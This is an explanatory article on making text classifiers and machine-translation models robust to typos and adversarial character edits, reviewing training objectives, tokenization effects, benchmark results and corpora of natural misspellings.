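# Training text models to withstand typos and adversarial character edits

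## What are character perturbations, and why do they break text models?

A character perturbation is a small edit to the letters of a text that leaves the words recognizable to a reader, such as *beuatiful* for *beautiful*. People make these edits accidentally when typing, and spammers make them deliberately to get words past a filter. Text models, the neural networks that classify, translate or answer questions about text, often fail on the edited version even though they handle the original correctly. One remedy is to train the model on misspelled text. Noise-augmented training adds misspellings chosen without reference to the model, while adversarial training adds the edits that most reduce the current model's performance.

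*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), places the turning point in research on misspellings at around 2010. Before then, most text on the web had gone through some editing, and researchers treated misspellings mainly as a matter for spelling correctors. Social networks then filled the web with unedited text, and neural networks, which learn their own representation of the input, raised the question of whether a separate correction step was necessary.

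### Edits and edit distance

Most experiments use four kinds of edit. Applied to the word *nature*, a swap exchanges two neighbouring letters (*nautre*), a deletion drops a letter (*natre*), an insertion adds one (*natuire*) and a substitution replaces one (*natuee*). Programs that imitate typing errors often replace a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, as in *natuee*, where E sits beside R on the keyboard.

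Such edits are only interesting if they preserve the meaning. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) therefore did not change the first or last letter of any word, and left words shorter than four letters and stopwords (very common words such as *the*) unedited. They based these limits on psycholinguistic studies in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters. Of 50 film reviews that their edits had caused a model to misclassify, 48 kept their sentiment for human readers, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews. Without such limits, an edit can produce a different word. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) found a classifier whose prediction changed when *choose your reaction* became *choose tour reaction*.

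Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A recursive algorithm computes it by comparing the first characters of the two strings. If they match, the algorithm removes both and continues with the rest. If they differ, it adds 1 to the smallest distance that remains after removing the first character from both strings (a substitution), from the first string only (a deletion) or from the second only (an insertion). Once one string is empty, the remaining distance is the length of the other.

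Removing the shared prefix *natu* from *nature* and *natuee* leaves *re* and *ee*, which differ by one substitution, so the Levenshtein distance is 1. Removing *na* from *nature* and *nautre* leaves *ture* and *utre*, which need two edits to match. Levenshtein distance therefore counts a swap of adjacent letters as two edits, while Pruthi and colleagues count it as one, so results "under one edit" from different experiments are not always comparable.

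### How text reaches the model

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first has to cut the text into units and look up a vector for each unit in a table. The effect of a typo depends largely on where the program cuts the text.

The oldest scheme uses whole words from a fixed list. A misspelled word is usually not on the list, so the program replaces it with one symbol used for all unknown words. The model loses that word completely but can still use the words around it. Less often, the typo spells another word on the list, and the model gets the wrong word.

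Most current models use a subword tokenizer, which learns a vocabulary of frequent character strings from a large text collection. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece, used in Google's BERT encoder, chooses the merges that most raise the likelihood of the training text. Both schemes keep common words as single tokens and split rare words into several pieces. This works well for *communicates*, which BERT's tokenizer splits into *communicate* and *s*.

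WordPiece handles typos badly. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats the step on what remains, so one wrong letter near the end can change how the whole word is split. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), it splits *natuee* into *nat*, *ue* and *e*. *Nat* is an English word with its own meaning, and nothing in the three vectors points to *nature*. *LiteToken* (2026) gives an example from the tokenizers of recent language models, where *assembly* is one token but *asssembly* becomes *ass* and *sembly*. *Sembly* is so rare in ordinary text that its vector has had little training. Larger language models handle such input better, but *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that it still hurts their performance.

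Very common typos may be an exception. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokenizer trained on web text may well have *teh* as a token, and a model can then learn what it means as it would for any other word.

A character CNN (convolutional neural network) represents a word using its letters instead of a vocabulary of word pieces. It gives each letter a vector, slides filters along the word that each respond to a few letters in a row, and pools the responses into one representation. In *nature*, a filter three letters wide passes over *nat*, *atu*, *tur* and *ure*. The typo *natuee* changes the last two of these sequences, but *nautre* changes all four, so a swap that hardly slows a human reader can leave the filter with none of the word's original sequences. Byte-level models treat each byte of the stored text as a unit, which for English means each letter.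 Substituting a letter then changes only one unit in the sequence.

Smaller units remove the fragmentation, but they seem to make models only somewhat more robust to typos. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers and measured the share of its accuracy each lost on altered questions. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model lost 4 per cent, against an average of 11. On English noise, which includes typos, scanning errors and spacing faults, it lost 14 per cent, against an average of 15. The best model in that category lost 10 per cent and used a vocabulary of 32,000 multi-character tokens.

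### Random noise, human error and attack

"Robustness to typos" can refer to robustness against synthetic noise, natural misspellings or attacks. In synthetic noise, a program picks the position and the edit, usually at random. Natural misspellings are errors that people actually made, and they follow patterns because people hit neighbouring keys, spell by ear and repeatedly get the same hard words wrong. Experimenters often take such errors from a list and insert them into clean sentences, a mixture that Sperduti and Moreo call hybrid. In an attack, the attacker tries many edits on one particular text and keeps whichever does the most damage. A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send in texts and observe the outputs.

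Average accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Suppose a sentence allows 200 one-letter edits, and exactly one of them changes the model's correct answer. A random edit leaves the answer unchanged 99.5 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can try all 200 will always find the one that changes it. If every sentence in a test set were like this one, the model would average 99.5 per cent accuracy under random edits and zero under attack.

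Real models show the same gap, though less starkly. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that BERT classified 92.9 per cent of sentences correctly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard collection of film-review sentences. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy to 86.1 per cent. One typo in the word with the largest gradient, to which the model's loss is most sensitive, lowered it to 69.0. Four randomly placed typos had about the same effect, lowering it to 67.1. The attack optimized only the choice of word, so one that also searched over the letters could lower accuracy further.

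Pruthi and colleagues ran that fuller search, trying every permitted swap, deletion, insertion and keyboard substitution on each SST sentence. Their BERT model fell from 90.3 to 45.8 under a single edit. A weaker model that used whole words fell only from 79.2 to 58.6, and one that used characters fell from 70.3 to 32.6. Their explanation is that a word-level model treats nearly every misspelling of *beautiful* as the same unknown word, whereas a character or subword model receives a different input for each one, which gives the attacker more options to try. Using characters or subwords can therefore help against accidental typos and still leave a model more exposed to deliberate ones.

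Training on random typos did not make the models in two studies robust to worst-case edits. When Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on an equal number of randomly misspelled examples, its accuracy under the worst single edit was 41.0 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent without this training. Huang and colleagues trained a small character CNN on SST with random keyboard substitutions, then tested every combination of up to three substitutions. Accuracy on clean text stayed at 79.8 per cent, but the model classified only 13.7 per cent of test sentences correctly under every combination, compared with 10.3 per cent when trained without the noise.

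### The two training objectives

The difference between average and worst case is already present in what each kind of training minimizes. Noise-augmented training minimizes an expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(x'\mid x)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and (x, y) is a text and its correct answer from the training data D. The noise distribution q(x′|x) assigns a probability to each misspelled version x′ of x. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's output f_θ(x′) is; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average. In practice, the training program draws a text, draws one noisy copy of it, computes the loss and adjusts θ slightly to reduce it. Over many steps, these draws approximate the average.

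Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x':\, d(x,x')\le k} \ell(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The edit distance is d, and k is the budget, the most edits an attacker may make. For each text, only the most harmful version within the budget counts. In both kinds of training, experimenters commonly include the loss on the clean text; Huang and colleagues weighted the clean and perturbed losses equally.

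An average can never exceed the maximum over the same set, so a model with a low worst-case loss on some text also has a low average loss on it under any noise that stays within k edits. A low average loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. If q gives a disastrous edit a probability of one in a thousand, that edit contributes only a thousandth of its loss to the first objective, so reducing that loss barely improves the objective. Even the second objective covers only the training texts. Pruthi and colleagues found that their adversarially trained models reached a low training error but still failed when the attack changed words they had not seen in training.

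The maximum is also impossible to compute exactly except in small cases. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give a bound on the number of strings within distance k of a text x:

$$|S_k(x)| \;\le\; (|\Gamma|+1)^k\,\big(2(|x|+k)-1\big)^k$$

S_k(x) is the set of those strings, |Γ| is the number of characters in the alphabet and |x| is the length of the text. For k = 1, the strings can be counted by adding an empty slot before, between and after the letters, which gives *Hello* 11 positions, or 2|x| + 1 in general. A single edit sets one position to any character in the alphabet or to empty. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and changing the letter is a substitution. With 26 letters, this gives at most 27 × 11 = 297 strings, a slight overcount because deleting either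 *l* produces the same *Helo*.

Sentences in SST-2, the two-class version of SST, average about 106 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, the upper bound is 5,964 strings for one edit, about 36 million for two and over 220 billion for three. The same result includes a lower bound that also grows exponentially with k. In a much narrower setting, with only one permitted substitute per character, Huang and colleagues counted exactly 1,436,026 versions of one sentence at three edits. The model would have to run on every version, and because its parameters change during training, all those runs would have to be repeated at every step. Adversarial training therefore uses a search that finds a harmful edit without guaranteeing that it is the worst. A greedy search keeps the most harmful single edit and then looks for a second one to add. HotFlip uses the model's gradient to predict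 which substitution will be most harmful.

### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unperturbed test text. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs it still handles correctly after an attacker picks the most harmful permitted edit it can find. A weak search overstates this accuracy by missing harmful edits. For example, Huang and colleagues' noise-trained character CNN scored 37.8 per cent against the HotFlip attack but 13.7 per cent under exhaustive testing.

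An attack that does not search exhaustively gives an upper bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, and verification gives a lower bound. If the correct class leads by a margin g, and a proof shows that no single edit can shift that lead by more than G, then fewer than g/G edits cannot change the answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses proofs of this kind to guarantee 38.80 per cent accuracy at distance 1 and 13.93 per cent at distance 2 on AG-News, a news classification dataset, for convolutional classifiers trained for the purpose.

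Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that an attacker changes. Worst-case accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. The accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' BERT fell from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent, a success rate of about 49 per cent. A success rate means little without the edit budget. The 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues reached 100 per cent against a BERT model on SST-2 when allowed up to ten edits anywhere in the sentence, though it needed only 1.47 on average.

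Translation has no single correct output, so translation experiments mostly report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference. BLEU computes what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. One wrong word in the middle of a sentence spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. A few mistranslated typos can therefore lower the score a lot, and translation models trained only on clean text lose much of their BLEU on misspelled input.

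## What did the first noise-trained translation models show?

Two papers from 2017 began noise-augmented training for translation. Sperduti and Moreo credit the earlier one with the first attempt to handle misspellings by adding them to the training data. Both papers used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one unit at a time. Transformers and then large language models have since replaced these networks, but the experiments are still informative. They varied the noise in training and the noise in testing separately, and so measured how far the benefit of training on one kind of noise extends to another.

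### Scrambled and flipped letters

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, perturbed clean text in three ways. Swapping moves through each word from left to right and exchanges neighbouring letters with a fixed probability at each position. Scrambling randomly reorders the inner letters of every word and leaves the first and last in place. Their "flips" randomly replace letters with any character in the set, including digits and punctuation, without using a gradient. Scrambling produces by far the most variants, with 720 possible orders for the six inner letters of *purchase* alone.

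They first tested morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number or tense. A network that built its word vectors from letters tagged about 95 per cent of words correctly on clean English text. Its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent when they either scrambled every word or swapped or flipped letters with a probability of 10 per cent. Training on the same kind of noise raised it above 90 per cent again. Training on swaps also raised accuracy on scrambled text by about 10 points, but slightly lowered it on flipped text. Training on flips helped with all three kinds of noise. In German, accuracy was similar whether 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the letters in the training text were flipped, so the type of noise mattered more than the amount.

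Translation is harder than tagging because a tagger can often infer a word's grammatical role from its neighbours, while a translator usually has to recover the word itself. Heigold and colleagues trained German–English models on clean text, then continued training them on a mixture in which half the sentences were clean, 20 per cent had swaps, 20 per cent had flips and 10 per cent had scrambled words. The swap and flip probabilities were 5 per cent. One model split the German text into BPE units, and the other built each word's vector from its letters. The table gives their BLEU scores before and after the noise training.

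| Test text | BPE, before | BPE, after | Letters, before | Letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Flips | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled words | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

Noise training helped both models, but the letter-based one gained far more on scrambled words. On swaps, the letter-based model came within 1.5 points of its original score on clean text, while the BPE model remained 6.6 points short. In one of the paper's examples, BPE keeps *used* whole but splits *uesd* into *u*, *es* and *d*. It also splits *pchasure*, a scrambled *purchase*, into *p*, *cha* and *sure*. A BPE model therefore has to learn a different combination of pieces for each misspelling, while a letter-based model always receives the same letters in a new order.

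A test sentence in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* shows a benefit of noise training and a drawback that BLEU scores barely reflect. In the German source, Mr Modi is on a five-day trip to Japan to strengthen economic ties. The letter-based model trained on clean text translated a scrambled version as "Hear is a member of the United States of America". After noise training, its translation began "Mr Prodi is working on a fictitious journey to Japan", which kept the destination and, later in the sentence, the economic relations. But the noise-trained model also wrote *Prodi* for *Modi* when the source was clean, an error the model trained on clean text did not make. One sentence is weak evidence, but a model trained to ignore small spelling differences could plausibly treat an unfamiliar name as a misspelling of a familiar one.

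All the test noise came from the same programs as the training noise. Heigold and colleagues recommended testing on real user input as a next step.

### Three systems and five noises

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added human errors to the comparison. They translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English with three systems:

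- **char2char**, an existing model that takes single characters as input and produces single characters as output.
- **Nematus**, a translation toolkit whose existing models used BPE units.
- **charCNN**, which they trained themselves on the talks. It represents each source word with a character CNN that has 1,000 filters, each six letters wide, and it produces whole English words.

The training sets for charCNN were small, with 235,000 sentences for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech.

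Four of their noises were synthetic. Swap exchanges two neighbouring inner letters once per word (*noise* becomes *nosie*). Mid shuffles all the inner letters (*nisoe*), and Rand shuffles the entire word (*iones*). Key replaces one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard (*noide*). Swap and Mid skip words shorter than four letters. The fifth noise, Nat, replaces words with misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays. A word with several recorded misspellings gets one at random, and a word with none stays unchanged.

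These noise levels are high. Key puts a typo in every word, and Nat alters 41 per cent of the words in the French test set, 40 per cent in the German and 51 per cent in the Czech. Comparisons between Nat and the synthetic noises therefore reflect both the kind of error and the number of words affected.

Every system trained on clean text translated noisy text badly. The French charCNN scored 42.54 BLEU on clean text, 17.42 under Nat, 10.52 under Swap, 8.26 under Key and 1.71 under Rand. In German, Nat lowered charCNN from 34.79 to 14.02, char2char from 29.97 to 12.68 and Nematus from 34.22 to 10.68. Under Key, Nematus fell to 0.61, compared with 6.40 for charCNN, but the two had different training data, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to their text units. The letter-based systems did not always do better, since Nematus had the highest score under Nat in Czech.

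Belinkov and Bisk also tried a German version of a well-known internet text about scrambled words, which claims that only the first and last letters of a word matter to a reader. A native German speaker who did not know the text translated it without trouble. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, and char2char repeated a phrase about the "most important features" of Cambridge. A spell checker recovered only part of the translation quality lost to natural errors in French and German.

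### Training on one noisy copy

To train charCNN on noise, Belinkov and Bisk replaced the source side of the training set with a noisy copy and left the English translations unchanged. They made this copy once for each kind of noise, so the model trained on the same misspelled version of each sentence in every pass through the data. They therefore estimated the expected loss that noise-augmented training minimizes from a single noise sample per sentence. They called the procedure "black-box adversarial training", but it is a form of noise-augmented training.

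For mixtures, the program picked one noise at random for each sentence. The table gives the French models' BLEU scores, with training text in rows and test noise in columns. The average also includes the score on clean text, which the noise-trained models still translated fairly well.

| Training text | Swap | Mid | Rand | Key | Nat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
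| Swap | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 23.20 |
| Mid | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 | 25.77 |
| Rand | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
| Key | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Nat | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
| Rand + Key | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
| Rand + Nat | 38.95 | 38.44 | 38.63 | 6.67 | 33.89 | 32.24 |
| Key + Nat | 17.33 | 10.54 | 1.52 | 38.62 | 34.66 | 23.52 |
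| Mix of Rand, Key and Nat | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Each model does well on the kind of noise it was trained on. The Swap-trained model scores 42.56 on swapped text, almost the same as the clean-trained model's 42.54 on clean text.

Swapping two inner letters (Swap) is one way of shuffling the inner letters (Mid), which is itself one way of shuffling the whole word (Rand). A model trained on Rand therefore also handles Mid and Swap, scoring about 39 on both, but a model trained on Swap scores only 2.72 on Rand. The Swap-trained model still scores 33.64 on Mid, probably because the two noises are nearly the same for short words. A four-letter word has only two inner letters, so shuffling them either swaps them or changes nothing.

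Training on one kind of noise, whether scrambling, keyboard typos or natural errors, did not carry over to the others, and sometimes it made the model worse. On keyboard typos, the clean-trained model scored 8.26, but the model trained on random shuffling scored 3.11. This is likely because a model trained on shuffled words can identify a word only by its set of letters, which a keyboard typo changes. On natural errors, no model trained only on synthetic noise scored above 18.71, compared with 17.42 for the clean-trained model. The German and Czech results have the same pattern. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues later got the opposite result on natural errors with a different mixture of synthetic noise, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019).

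The score of 36.00 for training and testing on Nat is weak evidence of how the model would handle other natural misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same table, which lists fewer than three errors per word on average. Many of the test errors had therefore already appeared in the training set. Belinkov and Bisk found that the share of test words missing from the training text rose with every type of synthetic noise but was about the same with natural errors as with clean text. The models trained on synthetic noise thus had to cope with new misspellings, while the Nat-trained model could do well partly by memorizing the table.

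The mixture of all three noises had the best average in each language. In French its lead over Rand + Key was only 0.19 points, but three of the six test conditions in the average are kinds of scrambling, which hides the mixture's main advantage, on natural errors. There it scored 31.77, 13 points more than Rand + Key. On Rand, Key and Nat noise, it scored 3 to 4 points below the model trained on that noise alone. It also produced a partly readable translation of the scrambled internet text, including the phrase "the only important thing for the first and last letter".

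### A model that ignores letter order

If scrambling is the problem, a model could avoid it by ignoring the order of the letters. Belinkov and Bisk built such a model, meanChar, which represents a word of n letters by the average of their vectors:

$$v(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

Here e(c_i) is the vector for the i-th letter. Since a sum does not depend on order, *noise*, *nisoe* and *iones* all have the same representation, so scrambling a word's letters cannot affect the translation. But real anagrams such as *listen* and *silent* also have the same representation, and the model has to use context to tell them apart.

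Trained on clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 in French and 27.53 in German, whether or not the test text was scrambled. These scores were 7 to 8 points below charCNN's on clean text but far above the clean-trained charCNN's on scrambled text. In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.73 even on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk tentatively attributed to the language's more complex word forms.

Ignoring letter order does not help when the letters themselves change. Replacing the *s* in *noise* with *d* moves the average character vector by one fifth of the difference between the vectors for *d* and *s*, and the rest of the network has not learned to handle the new average. In French, meanChar scored 4.27 under Key and 12.58 under Nat, both lower than the clean-trained charCNN's scores.

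Training meanChar on noise gave erratic results. Training on Key raised its French score under Key to 29.75, but the German model trained the same way scored only 8.84. After training on all three noises together, the French model scored about 3 on everything, including scrambled text, which its design should handle. These swings may reflect unstable training as much as the limits of the representation. The charCNN, which has no built-in protection against scrambling, was much more reliable when trained on the same mixture.

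### How one network handles several noises

A character CNN can learn to ignore letter order too. Each of charCNN's filters multiplies the letter vectors in a six-letter window by a set of weights and adds up the results. Weights that differ by position make a filter respond to letters in a particular order. If the weights are the same at all six positions, the response depends only on which letters are in the window.

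Belinkov and Bisk guessed that a network trained on several noises uses different filters for different noises, and they examined the weights for evidence. The letter vectors have 25 dimensions. For each dimension d, they calculated how much each filter's weights vary across the six positions, then averaged over the 1,000 filters:

$$V_d=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{f=1}^{1000}\operatorname{Var}\big(w_{f,d,1},\dots,w_{f,d,6}\big)$$

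In the Rand-trained model, these values were low in all 25 dimensions, so its filters had nearly uniform weights. In effect, it had learned something close to meanChar. The models trained on Key and Nat had much higher values, which fits with filters that detect letters in a particular order. The values for the model trained on the mixture fell in between.

This is consistent with the guess but does not establish it. Because V_d is an average over all the filters, an intermediate value could mean that some filters depend on order and others don't, or that all of them depend on it moderately. Examining the filters one by one, or switching some off and measuring the score on each type of noise, would distinguish the two explanations.

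### Later translation systems

According to Sperduti and Moreo, machine translation produced more work on misspellings between 2017 and 2022 than any other field. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) adapted a translation system to social media by imitating the noise typical of such text. Sperduti and Moreo also describe a 2021 method that appends the correct spelling of a misspelled source word to the end of the target sentence, so that the model has to learn the correction along with the translation. *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT20* (2020), which describes an entry in an annual translation competition, called adding noise to training data "widely applied", but the WeChat system replaced, deleted or reordered whole tokens, enabling each operation with a probability of 0.1.

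Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers to translate Latvian, Estonian and Lithuanian into English, using a wider range of noise than the 2017 papers and much more data. They wrote programs to generate ten kinds of noise. Six insert, delete, swap or mistype letters, add a diacritic, or substitute another valid word. Two alter the punctuation. The last two imitate writers who deliberately drop diacritics (*jūra* becomes *jura*) or spell them out phonetically (*juura*).

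Unlike Belinkov and Bisk, they kept the clean training text and added a noisy copy of equal size. They first trained a separate Latvian system for each kind of noise, starting from 4.5 million training examples. The baseline, trained without noise, scored 21.4 BLEU on clean text. Inserted, deleted, swapped or mistyped letters lowered its score only to between 19.5 and 20.2, but dropping the diacritics lowered it to 9.3, and spelling them out lowered it to 7.6. Training on the matching noise raised both of those scores to 21.2.

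Some types of noise were interchangeable in training. Training on swapped letters gave 21.3 on text with deleted letters, slightly better than the 21.1 from training on deletions, and it also gave the best result on inserted letters. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore left insertions, deletions and added commas out of their final mixture. This looks more favourable than the 2017 results, in which training on Swap noise worsened results on Key noise, but the noise was also much milder. Their printed examples have one altered word per sentence, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise altered nearly every word. Part of the gain was also general, since training on swapped letters added 0.8 points on mistyped letters and 0.6 on clean text.

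The final systems trained on 22 to 45 million original examples per language, plus a noisy copy that mixed the seven remaining noises equally. The Latvian system's average score across clean text and the noises rose from 16.0 to 19.0 BLEU, and the other two systems gained 1.9 and 2.2 points. Most of the Latvian gain came from text without diacritics, where the score rose from 10.8 to 18.8, compared with a rise from 17.6 to 19.0 on text with swapped letters. Scores on clean text increased slightly in all three languages. As in Heigold and colleagues' experiments, the same programs produced the training noise and the test noise, so these gains may not extend to errors that people make.

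Bergmanis and colleagues also measured how much a typo changes the output. In one Latvian sentence about Twitter users, swapping two letters in the word for *users* changed the translation to "Twitter's lieutenants", and a different swap in the same word produced "The Twitter countryside". To measure such changes, they translated a sentence and ten noisy versions of it, then calculated the translation edit rate, which is roughly the number of word edits needed to turn one translation into another, divided by its length. Noise training lowered the average rate from 0.29 to 0.11 in Latvian and by about half in the other two languages. This measure needs no human reference translation, but a system can score well by repeating the same mistake every time.

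## Where do realistic misspellings for training come from?

To train a model on errors that people make, experimenters need a record of what writers typed and what they meant to type. Ideally, annotators would correct every error in a large body of ordinary text and also supply the answers for the task, such as translations. According to *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), this would take immense effort because it requires well-educated annotators for many tasks, subject areas and languages. Misspellings are also fairly rare in most text, so annotators would have to read a lot of it to find enough. Most experimenters instead reuse errors from corpora built for other purposes, or write programs that imitate human errors.

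### Corpora of real misspellings

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles. When an editor changes a single word in a sentence, the old and new forms are often a misspelling and its correction. The French corpus WiCoPaCo consists of such edits, most of which fix diacritics, homophones or verb forms. Belinkov and Bisk obtained misspellings of 65,156 words from it. For German, they used another set of Wikipedia revisions called RWSE, short for "real-word spelling errors", which are misspellings that happen to be other valid words.

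Edit histories leave out typos that writers fixed before saving the page, and they include edits that aren't corrections. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that WikiTypos, a multilingual collection of Wikipedia edits, includes edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

Essays by language learners are a second source. Belinkov and Bisk took misspellings of 6,036 Czech words from CzeSL, a collection of essays by non-native speakers with errors marked by hand. For German, they combined RWSE with the learner corpus MERLIN because both were small, but still had misspellings of only 1,344 words. Hand annotation should give more reliable pairs than edit histories, but many learner errors come from not knowing the language. The Czech essays contain wrong inflections and pronouns,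 and forms such as *matke* for *matce*, where the writer missed a consonant change that Czech grammar requires. A native speaker typing in a hurry would seldom make that mistake.

The GitHub Typo Corpus (2020) collects typo corrections in many languages from the edit histories of software projects. Sperduti and Moreo list it among several databases that could supply errors for training or testing but that, to their knowledge, nobody had used this way. Older English lists, such as the Birkbeck spelling error corpus and Wikipedia's page of common misspellings, pair wrong and right spellings without the surrounding sentence. Much of the Birkbeck material was originally handwriting, which contains no keyboard slips.

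The MTNT dataset keeps the errors in their original sentences. It has 75,005 entries from the discussion site Reddit, for translation between English and either French or Japanese. Sperduti and Moreo know of no other public resource that collects natural misspellings for research. MTNT's creators searched for noisy comments using vocabularies, text normalization tools and language models that flag improbable text. This search probably favours obvious errors over subtle ones.

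Search logs record what people typed before anyone could edit it. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2019 project that used an internal log of Facebook queries to estimate how likely people are to type one character when they mean another, given the word and its context. The project then used these estimates to create pairs of correct and misspelled words, so the misspellings come from a model of human errors rather than directly from the log.

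Keystroke logs also capture typos that the writer deleted. An easier method is to ask people to copy a text without letting them correct it, as one 2021 experiment did with questions from a question-answering test. This gives errors in their natural context along with the intended text. But the correct spelling was presumably in view, so the method is better at capturing slips of the fingers than errors from not knowing how to spell a word.

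### Lookup-table injection

Most of these corpora lack the translations or class labels needed to train a model, so experimenters copy the misspellings into a translated or labeled dataset. They first use the corpora to build a table that lists each correct word with its recorded misspellings. A program then replaces each word in the clean dataset that appears in the table with one of its misspellings, and keeps the original translation or label.

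Suppose a German table lists *Naturlich* and *Näturlich* as misspellings of *Natürlich*, *Eltren* as a misspelling of *Eltern*, and *sebst* as a misspelling of *selbst*, all taken from Belinkov and Bisk's data. The sentence *Natürlich kommen die Eltern selbst* ("Of course the parents are coming themselves") then becomes either *Naturlich kommen die Eltren sebst* or *Näturlich kommen die Eltren sebst*, with equal probability. The words *kommen* and *die* stay the same because the table has no entries for them.

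Injection can only alter words that have an entry in the table of misspellings. In Belinkov and Bisk's test sets, at most about half the words had one. A larger table does not necessarily help. The French table contained 48 times as many different words as the German one but covered almost the same share of the test text, because a few common words make up much of any text. Among words longer than four letters, which tend to attract more typos, coverage fell to 25 per cent in German and 32 per cent in Czech.

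The program also ignores context. One German writer spelled *sieht* ("sees") as *zieht* ("pulls"). With this pair in the table, *Er sieht den Wagen* ("He sees the cart") can become *Er zieht den Wagen*, which is also correct German for "He pulls the cart". The model then has to learn two different translations of the same sentence. Because Belinkov and Bisk used only single-word replacements, their noise contains no errors that join two words or split one.

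Injecting errors also changes how often they occur. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every occurrence of each word that had a recorded misspelling, so the correct spellings of those words almost disappeared from the training text. This probably explains why their French character CNN trained on natural errors scored lower on clean text (28.77 BLEU) than on misspelled text (36.00). The German and Czech models trained on natural errors also did worse on clean text. Replacing only some occurrences of each word would keep the correct spellings in the training data.

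Using one table for both training and test text, as Belinkov and Bisk did, also lets a model memorize many of the test errors. When a word has m recorded misspellings and the program replaces it n times in the training text, choosing at random each time, the chance that a particular misspelling occurs there at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the training and test misspellings are drawn at random from the same table. If a word has three equally likely misspellings and is replaced ten times in the training text, there is a 98 per cent chance that the misspelling used in the test also appeared in training. Dividing the pairs of words and misspellings into separate training and test tables before injection would prevent this overlap, and the test would then measure how well the model handles misspellings it has never seen.

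### What real errors look like

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their German errors by hand. They classed 34 per cent as phonetic and 32 per cent as omitted letters. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters, inserted letters and spelling variants. The phonetic errors included *Tud* for *Tut*, since German speakers pronounce a final *d* as *t*, and *gekrigt* for *gekriegt*, where the missing *e* only marks a long vowel. The omissions included *Babysiter* and *Hausschue* (for *Hausschuhe*, "slippers").

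With so few examples, the true share of phonetic errors in the data could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. The two main categories also overlap. *Gekrigt*, for example, has a phonetic cause, but the writer made the error by leaving out a letter.

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) classifies the errors in the same three languages by type of edit rather than by cause. A single substitution, insertion, deletion or swap accounted for 64 per cent of the Czech errors, 80 per cent of the German and 70 per cent of the French. A generator that makes one edit per word cannot produce the rest, such as *Temer* for *Thema* ("topic"), a difference of three edits.

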